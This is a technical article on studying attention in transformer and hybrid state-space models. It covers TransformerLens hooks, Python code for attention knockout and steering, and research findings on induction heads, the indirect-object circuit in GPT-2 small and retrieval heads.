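| Layer | Derived table | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | None in the June documentation | Each channel has its own decays, and so its own table |
| Mamba-2 | One per head | The default leaves out how strongly each token writes |
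| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | The formula leaves out overwriting |

For Mamba-2, the method `compute_effective_attention` returns an array with the same four dimensions as a layer's attention patterns. TransformerLens recommends it only for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, because the resources it needs grow with the square of the length. By default, a token with a tiny step size can look as important as one that writes a hundred times more strongly. Setting `include_dt_scaling=True` corrects this. The array then reproduces the output of the state-space computation exactly, except for each token's direct contribution to its own position, which the layer adds separately.

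The gated DeltaNet method has a more serious problem, which is that its formula has no term for erasure. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module*, as of April 2026, the method multiplies the match between query and key by the write strength and the decays. In the three-token example it would return 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 instead of 0.576, 0.6 and −0.5, which reverses the order of the first two tokens. The documentation warns of a different inaccuracy: the method uses queries and keys from before the kernel scales them to length 1, which gives tokens with long keys too much weight.

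The hooks provide everything needed for a more accurate table, since they expose the queries, keys, write strengths and decays. The following function computes it for one head and one text:

```python
import torch
from torch.nn.functional import normalize

def delta_table(q, k, beta, log_decay):
    q, k = normalize(q.float(), dim=-1), normalize(k.float(), dim=-1)
    left = torch.zeros_like(k)            # what remains of each token's key
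    rows = []
    for t in range(len(k)):
        left = left * log_decay[t].exp()
        left = left - beta[t] * (left @ k[t])[:, None] * k[t]
        left[t] = beta[t] * k[t]
        rows.append(left @ q[t])
    return torch.stack(rows)
```

The inputs come from `hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_beta` and `hook_log_decay`. Several value heads can share one query and key head, so each value head must first be matched to its query and key head. Multiplying the table by the values from `hook_v` should reproduce `hook_recurrence_out`. The two may differ by a constant factor, because some kernels also scale the queries, but any other difference indicates a mistake.

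These hooks work only while the model processes a prompt. During generation, TransformerLens uses Hugging Face's code for the computation and records only the layer's input and output. Running the finished text through the model in a single pass avoids this problem.

Testing has lagged behind new features in TransformerLens. In June, the project still described its Mamba support as experimental. It reported 81 tests for the two Mamba adapters and outputs identical to Hugging Face's, but the library's main verification suite didn't cover state-space models. By September, a copy of the repository on GitCode included adapters for FalconMamba, Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models and Bamba, IBM's hybrid of Mamba-2 and softmax attention. It also mentioned an optional step-by-step computation for Mamba-1. The contributors had verified the new adapters on tiny test models, but not yet on the full-size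 models, which have 7 to 35 billion parameters.

### What the softmax layers of a hybrid leave out

Qwen3-Next has three gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_next module*, so a 48-layer model of this design has ordinary attention patterns in 12 layers. Kimi Linear uses the same ratio, with latent attention in its softmax layers.

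The output of `output_attentions` is easy to misread in a 48-layer model where only the last layer in each group of four uses softmax attention. If the software returns only the softmax layers, the list has 12 entries instead of 48, and entry 5 belongs to layer 23, not layer 5 (counting from zero). The length of the list shows which numbering applies.

A study of only those 12 layers misses all the information that moves between positions in the other 36. In the chicken example, a gated DeltaNet layer could carry information from "chicken" to "tired" even if every softmax head gave that pair a probability near 0. A missing link in the attention patterns is therefore much weaker evidence that no information moved in a hybrid than in an ordinary transformer. A strong link is also harder to interpret, because the linear layers, like earlier softmax layers, mix information between positions.

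For some questions, the softmax layers may still be the right place to look. Michalak's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, tested Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma on finding a sentence hidden in a long text. Michalak disabled attention and manipulated it in other ways, and concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on the self-attention layers. This fits the limited memory of a fixed-size state. However, the experiments show only that retrieval fails without softmax attention. The recurrent layers may also be needed, for example to prepare the keys that make the sentence findable. Neither RecurrentGemma nor Jamba uses the delta rule, so the result may not carry over to Qwen3-Next or Kimi Linear.

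A bug in Transformers shows that someone who looks only at attention can miss a fault in the linear layers. According to SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, Qwen3.5's linear layers used their saved state only when the model processed one new token at a time. If a user ran a prompt, kept the cache and then fed in several tokens at once, those layers started again from an empty state. The softmax layers would still have had the prompt's keys and values, so their patterns could look plausible even though three quarters of the layers had lost their state from the prompt. Hugging Face has fixed the bug. Comparing the predictions with those from a single uncached pass would reveal this kind of error.

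### Methods that don't use a table

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026) studies the internal values of state-space models directly and identifies small sets of activations in Mamba models that limit performance. Multiplying these activations by a constant while the model runs improved results by an average of 8.27 percent across five models and six benchmarks. The experiment shows the effect of changing the values, which a derived table alone can't show, but it doesn't identify which earlier token supplied the information.

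*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a 2026 blog post, addresses both kinds of question. It trains transcoders for Mamba layers. A transcoder is a simpler network that imitates a layer using features a person can often interpret. The post then derives formulas for how one feature affects another through the layer's changing state. For studying a hybrid, this has an advantage over a table of tokens because it traces what information moves as well as where it comes from. But the circuits describe the transcoders, so they explain the original model only as far as the transcoders imitate it accurately.

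## How can attention be changed during a run, and what does each change test?

The model returns the arrays in `outputs.attentions` after the run has finished, so editing them doesn't change its prediction. To affect the prediction, an edit must change either the scores before the softmax or the attention probabilities before the head uses them to compute the weighted sum of the values.

Replacing the attention pattern in the output of a layer's whole attention part doesn't affect the model's computation, because the attention function in Transformers has already multiplied the pattern by the values before returning it. The user later reads the replaced pattern, but the residual stream still receives the original output. Dumas's nnterp avoids this problem for the models it supports by letting users change the attention probabilities at the point where the model computes them.

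### Which TransformerBridge hooks accept edits?

TransformerBridge uses the name `hook_pattern` for all models, but the hook isn't always in the same place. For GPT-2, the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) computes the scores, passes them through `hook_attn_scores`, applies the softmax and multiplies the result by the values. Editing the scores therefore changes the output. Editing the pattern should too, since a comment in the code places `hook_pattern` in the same computation.

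The library's plain component, `AttentionBridge`, uses Hugging Face's code for the whole computation and adds hooks to its inputs and outputs. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.native.model module*, `AttentionBridge` fires `hook_pattern` on the pattern that the attention module returns. The module has already computed its output by then, so the hook can probably be used to read the pattern but not to change the output.

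The table follows the descriptions that TransformerLens gave of its components in June 2026.

| Component | Models named in the documentation | Does an edit of `hook_pattern` take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| `JointQKVAttentionBridge` | GPT-2 | It should |
| `JointQKVPositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge` | Pythia | It should |
| `PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge` | Gemma 3 | It should; the component recomputes attention step by step |
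| `MLAAttentionBridge` | DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 | It should, for the same reason |
| `CodeGenAttentionBridge`, `MPTALiBiAttentionBridge` | CodeGen, MPT | It should |
| `BloomAttentionBridge` | BLOOM | Unclear; one passage describes a hooked computation, another describes handing it to Hugging Face |
| `AttentionBridge` | Models that keep their original attention code, for example because of a learned sink | Probably not |

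Printing `type(bridge.blocks[5].attn)` shows which component a model uses. A direct test is more reliable:

```python
def attend_to_first(pattern, hook):
    pattern = torch.zeros_like(pattern)
    pattern[..., 0] = 1
    return pattern

normal = bridge(prompt)
edited = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern", attend_to_first)])
print((edited - normal).abs().max())
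```

The function makes every token attend only to the first token. Each row still sums to 1 and no token attends to a later one, so the edit can't produce NaNs. If the model's output differs by exactly 0 with and without the edit, the hook only records the pattern, and changing it there doesn't affect the run.

### What each change tests

The three-token example shows how much the interventions differ. Its scores are 2, 1 and 0, and its value vectors are (0.1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), as in the output gate example.

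| Change | Probabilities | Head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.801, 0.090) | |
| Mask the score of token 1 | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | (2.193, 0.269) | What happens if the head can't attend to token 1? |
| Set the probability of token 1 to zero | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.734, 0.090) | What does token 1's own contribution do? |
| Patch in a pattern from another input | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | (0.610, 0.700) | Do the two inputs differ in effect because the head attends to different tokens? |
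| Freeze the pattern and double the value of token 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.801, 0.180) | What does a change in content do if attention stays the same? |
| Attend equally to all tokens | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (1.033, 0.333) | Does it matter that the head prefers some tokens? |
| Ablate the head | | (0, 0) | Does the head matter at all? |

Masking a token happens before the softmax, so the remaining tokens share its probability. Token 1 contributed a vector of length 0.067, but masking it triples token 2's probability, which raises the length of the head's output from 0.806 to 2.210. If the model's answer then changes, the likely cause is the extra weight on token 2 rather than the loss of token 1. Setting token 1's probability to zero after the softmax removes only that token's contribution, so it better tests what the token supplied.

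Zeroing a probability and then dividing the row by its new sum gives the same result as masking, except in gpt-oss, where some of the probability freed by masking goes to the learned sink. With a sink score of 2, masking token 1 leaves tokens 2 and 3 with 0.245 and 0.090, while zeroing alone leaves them with 0.147 and 0.054.

Patching a pattern is a form of activation patching in which a head applies the attention pattern from one input to the values from another. The two inputs must have the same number of tokens, and their tokens should play corresponding roles. The chicken sentences are suitable if "tired" and "wide" are one token each. In a causal model, the rows before the last word are identical in both sentences, so patching can only have an effect from that word onward.

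In the reverse test, called freezing a pattern, the researcher changes the input or a vector in the residual stream but makes the head keep its original attention probabilities. Any effect the change still has through that head must come through its values. In their thought experiment with saved patterns, Elhage and colleagues freeze the patterns of all heads at once.

The effects of changing only the probability and only the value usually don't add up to the effect of changing both. Suppose a head gives a name a probability of 0.2 in one text and 0.8 in another, and the relevant entry of the name's value vector is 1 in the first text and 5 in the second. The name's contribution, which is the probability times the value, rises from 0.2 to 4.0. Changing only the probability raises it by 0.6, and changing only the value raises it by 0.8. The other 2.4 of the increase appears only when both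 change, so assigning it to either one would be arbitrary.

Freezing attention also doesn't explain why the head produced its pattern. A Transformer Circuits Thread update that introduces a way to decompose attention calls this gap a "major missing piece" in its earlier method.

**Fixed and average patterns.** Replacing a head's attention probabilities with equal ones for all available tokens removes any difference in how much it attends to each. Replacing them with an average over many texts keeps the parts of the pattern that don't depend on the text, such as attention to the previous token. If the head works as well on a task with the average pattern as with the one it computes for each text, the task doesn't depend on how the head's attention varies between texts. The average must be taken over rows with the same number of available tokens, or by distance from the current token.

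**Ablating a head** replaces its output with zero or with an average output. This measures the head's importance but doesn't separate the effect of its attention pattern from the effect of its values. It works with any backend, because the researcher can edit the heads' outputs after the fused kernel finishes and before the output matrix is applied. The researcher can also set a token's value vector to zero before the kernel runs, which gives the same output as setting that token's whole attention column to zero after the softmax.

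### Blocking attention without eager attention

Masking doesn't require a stored pattern either. SDPA accepts a custom mask with four dimensions (batch, 1, query position, key position), where the 1 means that all heads share it. The following code stops the last token from attending to "The cat" in "The cat sat on the mat":

```python
model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa")
ids = inputs["input_ids"]
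n = ids.shape[1]
mask = torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool, device=ids.device).tril()
mask[-1, 1:3] = False            # position 0 holds Llama's start token
outputs = model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask[None, None])
```

Hugging Face explains that Transformers uses such a mask as it is and doesn't create its own. The user's mask therefore has to include the causal mask, any padding and any sliding window. In a model with windowed layers, the mask above would let those layers attend to the whole text, so a run with it would differ from a normal one even if the chosen links weren't blocked.

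At 8,192 tokens, this boolean mask takes 67 MB, compared with 4.3 GB for one layer's attention patterns. At 131,072 tokens it takes 17 GB, which is a lot but still far less than the patterns take. FlexAttention can apply the same restriction without listing every pair, using a function of the text, head, query and key indices. For gpt-oss, which doesn't support SDPA, the user can convert the mask to numerical form and run eager attention.

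A mask passed to the model applies in every layer. To block links in only some layers, a researcher can change the mask in a custom attention function:

```python
layers = range(6, 11)

def sdpa_knockout(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    if module.layer_idx in layers:
        if attention_mask is None:
            n = query.shape[2]
            attention_mask = torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool,

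device=query.device).tril()[None, None]
        attention_mask = attention_mask.clone()
        attention_mask[..., -1, 1:3] = False
    return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)
```

The function needs the same two registrations as the earlier function that saved the last row. It builds a causal mask when it receives none, because Transformers may leave causal masking to SDPA. The code assumes a single pass over one text without a cache. Expanding the mask's second dimension to the number of heads allows links to be blocked in individual heads.

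### Attention knockout and factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used masking, which they called attention knockout, to study how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The last position produces the answer, and information about Beats Music can reach it only through attention. Blocking that attention in different layers should therefore show in which layers the information arrives.

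They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 (48 layers) and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 queries per model that the model answered correctly. They blocked every head in a window of consecutive layers, 9 for GPT-2 and 5 for GPT-J, from attending from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the remaining tokens. They moved the window through the network and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

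Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to receive information about the relation (the kind of fact the sentence is about) first, and then the answer from the subject. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

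In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether attention supplies the answer itself or only information that later layers use to work it out. They converted each attention layer's output at the last position into scores over the vocabulary, then counted how often the top-scoring token in at least one layer was the model's final answer. The table gives their results for GPT-2.

| What the last position could attend to | Queries where attention delivered the answer |
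|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only itself and the last token of the subject | 44.4% |
| Only itself | 32.9% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the first token of the text | 0% |

Letting the last position attend to one well-chosen token besides itself restored part of what it had lost. This fits the paper's account that the model gathers facts about the subject at the subject's last token. In GPT-2, cancelling the feedforward updates at that token over 10 early layers reduced the share of subject-related words among its top 50 vocabulary tokens by about 88 percent, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent.

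The 32.9 percent in the third row is harder to explain. If the last position could attend only to itself and the answer still appeared, the information had probably arrived in layers where attention wasn't blocked, or the wording of the question was enough to guess the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

Knockout and setting a token's value vector to zero both stop information from that token, but they can give different effect sizes for the same link because knockout raises the other tokens' probabilities and zeroing the value leaves them unchanged. Geva and colleagues, who use knockout, consider its blocking effect to be the same as that of zeroing value vectors, the method used in concurrent work by Mohebbi and others.

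*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole attention and feedforward parts in several model families. In Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contributed more to recall at the subject's last token than the feedforward parts did, the reverse of what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. The experiment didn't block individual attention links, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the last position collects information from the subject in later layers. But it suggests that the earlier stage of recall varies between model families, so a current model may not work like GPT-2.

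### Attention steering

Researchers also change attention to make a model follow part of its prompt. Zhang, Singh and colleagues introduced this use, and a method for it called PASTA, in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023). The user marks a passage, such as an instruction that the model tends to ignore. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention probabilities of all unmarked tokens by a small factor, such as 0.01, and then divides each row by its new sum. If the user marks token 2 in the three-token example, the probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.026, 0.970 and 0.004.

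Because not every head is suitable, PASTA steers one head at a time on a small set of tasks and keeps the heads that help across them. Zhang and colleagues reported an average accuracy improvement of 22 percent for LLaMA-7B. This is causal evidence that increasing attention to a passage in those heads can increase the passage's influence. It doesn't show that too little attention caused the model's original failure to follow the instruction.

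Multiplying a probability by 0.01 and rescaling the row has the same effect as adding log 0.01, or −4.605, to the score. A numerical mask under SDPA can do this with −4.605 in place of minus infinity, so this kind of steering doesn't need eager attention. The custom function above can steer only certain heads and layers by adding a different mask for each.

A fixed factor has a larger effect in some rows than in others. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) therefore adjusts the steering to the share of attention that the marked passage already receives. If the share is p and the target is t, adding

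log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p))

to the marked tokens' scores reaches the target exactly. Raising token 2 from 0.245 to 0.5 takes an addition of 1.127. The current share p can come from the log-sum-exp, so even this version doesn't require a stored pattern, although it does require the scores of the marked tokens.

FlashAttention doesn't accept such masks, so *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) edits the keys of the marked tokens before the kernel runs. It looks for directions in the keys that raise attention to relevant text and strengthens those directions. The same edit raises the score more for some queries than for others, so its effect can vary with the current token, but the resulting probability is harder to predict than with a mask. An edited key that enters the cache affects every token the model generates afterwards.

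### Unusual internal states

An intervention can produce internal vectors that never occurred during training. In the three-token example, masking nearly triples the length of the head's output, and later layers may work poorly with a vector that long, whatever information it carries. A drop in performance would then be a side effect of the intervention and wouldn't show that the blocked link was important.

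Comparing interventions of similar size can partly separate a specific effect from general damage. Geva and colleagues applied the same block at different layers, and the effect of blocking attention to the subject peaked in different layers from the effect of blocking attention to the other tokens. General damage from masking wouldn't easily explain this difference. Another control is to block the same number of unrelated tokens with a similar total attention probability. Patching in a pattern from a real text is less disruptive than inventing one, but the combination of one text's pattern with another's values may still never occur naturally.

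Steering carries the same risk, because a factor of 0.01 almost eliminates a head's attention to the unmarked text, and the marked passage may depend on that text for its meaning. Trying several factors shows whether the effect grows steadily or the model's answers suddenly get much worse.

### Compensation in later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer's output was removed, a later layer often changed its own output to make up for part of the loss. This effect, also called self-repair, appeared even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that would have encouraged such backups.

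A small effect from ablating a component is weak evidence that the component does nothing, because later heads can compensate. Suppose a head raises the correct answer's score by 2 in a normal run. If a researcher ablates that head and later heads add 1.5 more than usual, the score falls by only 0.5, and the head looks much less important than it is.

Some self-repair comes from normalisation rather than a backup mechanism. A model normalises the final residual vector before computing its next-token scores. Suppose this vector is (3, 4), where the first entry favours the correct answer. Dividing by the vector's length of 5 gives that entry a value of 0.6. Ablating a head that contributed 1 to the first entry leaves (2, 4), which has a length of 4.47, so the normalised entry is 0.447. Dividing by the old length would have given 0.4, so the shorter length makes up nearly a quarter of the loss.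 *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified this as one of two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair, and found that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies considerably between texts.

To measure compensation, a researcher can run the ablation twice. In the first run, the later layers respond freely. In the second, the researcher fixes their outputs and the final normalisation's scale at their values from the normal run, which isolates the head's direct effect on the answer. The difference between the two runs doesn't measure compensation alone, because the head may also have supplied information that later layers needed, and losing it has the opposite effect to compensation. Ablating the head together with its suspected backups gives a clearer result, if the researcher can identify them.

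### Information that has already moved

Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once because blocking attention between two positions in one layer doesn't undo what passed between them in earlier layers. Information can also take an indirect route, as in the chicken example. Information about the company can reach the last position through the word "owned".

Blocking attention only from the last position to the subject, in all layers, removes the direct route between them. Also blocking attention from "is" and "owned" to the subject removes the indirect routes, so the answer can no longer depend on which company the sentence names. The difference between the two results shows how much information the indirect routes could carry, but not how much they carried in the normal run, because the model may rely on them more when the direct route is blocked.

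In a hybrid model, attention masks cannot block information that flows through the linear layers. A large effect from masking still shows that the model depended on the blocked links under the test conditions, but finding no effect is very weak evidence that it did not.

### Choosing a baseline

Every intervention replaces a normal value with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds roughly the vector (0.8, 0.1) in every text. Replacing its output with zero may make the model's predictions much worse, because later layers were trained with that vector present. Replacing it with its average output would change almost nothing. Both results are correct, because the model needs the constant vector but the head's output carries almost no information about the particular text.

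The same applies to attention patterns. If a head always attends to the previous token, replacing its pattern with equal attention to all tokens changes it drastically, but replacing it with the head's average pattern barely changes it. Using a pattern from another text tests only what differs between the two texts. With the chicken sentences, such a patch could show whether a head's choice between "chicken" and "road" matters, but not whether the model needs the head to form a grammatical sentence, because that role would be the same in both runs.

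The choice of baseline therefore depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a head supplies information specific to a text, a researcher should replace its output with an average or with the output from a contrasting text. To test whether the model could run without the head, the researcher should remove it completely. If two reasonable baselines for the same claim give different answers, reporting only the larger effect would overstate the evidence.

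## What have attention patterns helped to discover about models?

One run of a model produces the attention patterns of all its heads, but testing a head usually takes at least one further run. Researchers therefore use the patterns to choose which of a model's hundreds of heads to test. An early study, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), found heads that pick out the direct object of a verb, the determiner of a noun, the object of a preposition, or another mention of the same person or thing. Other heads attended to punctuation-like separator tokens or to tokens at a fixed distance. Attention often matched grammar closely, but this did not show whether BERT's predictions depended on these heads. Later studies added interventions to answer such questions.

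### Induction heads

If a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again, an induction head attends from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. In general, on a sequence A B … A, it attends from the second A to B and raises the probability of B. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before it.

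Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then defined them by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time.
- Copying: the head raises the score of the token it attends to.

Random tokens are useful here because nothing the model learned in training helps to predict them, so any success on the second copy must come from the first. The following code computes the prefix-matching score of every head in layer 5, using the model loaded earlier:

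```python
model.set_attn_implementation("eager")
n = 50
half = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (1, n), device=model.device)
tokens = torch.cat([half, half], dim=1)
a = model(tokens, output_attentions=True).attentions[5][0].float()
score = a.diagonal(1 - n, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)[:, 1:].mean(-1)   # one per head
```

For each token in the second copy, the last line takes the attention probability on the token that followed its first occurrence, then averages these probabilities over the 50 rows. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. The score varies a little with the random tokens, so it is worth averaging over many sequences.

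The prefix-matching score covers only the attention half of the definition of an induction head. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a head's behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. It found that a prefix-matching score identified those examples less well than a measure that included the head's values and output.

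Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference rose abruptly during training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. (Nats are the usual unit of prediction error; an improvement of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads appeared in the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to hold the previous-token head.

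The timing alone is weak evidence, because something else, such as the layers learning to work together, could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which makes the partner head unnecessary. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The strongest evidence came from ablating heads, which showed that almost all in-context learning in small models without feedforward layers came from induction heads. The researchers did not ablate heads in their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and called their evidence there correlational.

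Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 also handled a made-up classification task, in which lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3" followed a hidden rule. From the colon, the head directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category.

### What induction heads do for few-shot learning

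Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to perform a task on a new case after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads also explain this ability. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

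The rival explanation was function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, for example "give the capital of this country". Researchers find these heads by intervention instead of by their attention patterns:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Take a prompt in which the example answers have been shuffled, so that it no longer demonstrates the task.
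3. Insert the average output there and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads therefore also removed heads with some function-vector behaviour.

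To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, but ablating the function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head had similar effects, which helps explain why studies of small models had favoured induction.

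The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In models with at least 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this advantage more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Induction heads therefore do contribute to in-context learning in the original sense, but the evidence goes against the claim that they also drive few-shot learning in larger models.

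Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this, but Yin and Steinhardt left that experiment to future work.

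More recent measurements also show limits to how much a few high-scoring heads can explain. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. This removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the improvement in prediction that the models get when random text is repeated. The low figures may be partly due to other induction heads compensating for the ablated ones.

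Attention on ordinary text also differs from attention on random tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that classic induction accounts for less than 2 percent of all attention when a 7-billion-parameter model reads prose. Nearly all heads that strongly favoured a one-token match attended even more when the match was longer, so a repeated "Mr and Mrs" would attract more attention than a repeated "Mrs". The random-token score identifies these heads but doesn't measure how they respond to longer matches.

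### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name (here "Mary") above the wrong one ("John") 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

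Wang and colleagues started with an intervention and used attention patterns to interpret the results. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, so it measures the head's direct effect on the answer together with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along paths that reach chosen receivers without passing through other heads. They got the replacement output by running the model on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names.

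With the model's final scores as the receiver, heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 stood out for favouring the correct name. From the last position, they gave "Mary" an average attention probability of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the names they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed the vector at a name through each head's value and output matrices and converted the result into vocabulary scores. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called these three heads name-mover heads.

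Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attended to the names, but lowered the score of the name they attended to. Their attention patterns alone would have suggested that they help the model answer correctly.

**Inhibition heads.** The name movers' patterns show that they attend more to "Mary" than to "John", but not why. Wang and colleagues applied path patching again, with the name movers' queries as the receiver, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 with a large effect. These heads write information that makes the name movers attend less to "John". Their own patterns could easily be misread as promoting "John" as the answer, because they attend mainly from the last position to the second "John". Path patching to the final scores had missed these heads because they influence the scores through the name movers.

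The inhibition heads mostly transmit the position of the first "John", which they get from earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Two of those earlier heads are induction heads, which would usually promote whatever followed the first "John". In this circuit, their output instead marks that "John" has already appeared, and where.

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers together, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5 percent. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found eight backup heads that had taken over. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers, and another attended to the first "John" and copied it. Studying the intact model's attention patterns would not have picked out these eight as a group.

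Wang and colleagues suspected that the model developed these backup heads because it was trained with dropout, but the Hydra Effect study found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers knocked out everything outside it, it preserved 87 percent of the score difference. A smaller version without the backup heads and the two heads that lower the score did about as well, so this figure is poor evidence that a circuit is complete. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compares the results. For some sets of heads found by a targeted search, the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score difference of 3.56. The circuit explains much of the model's normal behaviour but leaves out parts that the model can use.

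If the model rejects "John" because the name appears twice, mentioning "Mary" twice should make it prefer the wrong name more often. As predicted, adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of this error from 0.7 to 23 percent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reran the task and found that GPT-2 small was 79.7 percent accurate, far below the 99.3 percent reported by Wang and colleagues. This is probably because the rerun counted an answer as correct only if the right name was the model's top prediction, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

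### Retrieval heads

A common test for long-context models hides a short statement, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the statement answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked at which heads attend to the needle while the model repeats it. A head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold when the model generates that token:

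1. The head's highest attention probability falls inside the needle.
2. The token there is the same as the one being generated.

The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit. The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In the models they studied, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero.

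Wu and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads on a new set of needles. Masking 50 heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's score on the test to below 50 percent, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. Models often returned part of the needle when only some retrieval heads were masked, and made up fluent but wrong answers when more were masked. Masking also reduced the quality of Mistral 7B's answers about recent news articles by up to 23 percent, so the heads matter beyond the artificial test used to identify them.

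The score counts only literal copying. If the text says that a shop closes on "the day after Monday" and the model answers "Tuesday", a head that attends to exactly the right phrase gets no credit, because none of the words it attends to appears in the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) therefore selects heads by how much attention passes from the question to the relevant part of the text, using examples from realistic tasks. *DySCO* (2026), which adjusts attention while a model generates text, uses the same selection method because it had transferred well to other subjects and to long-context reasoning.

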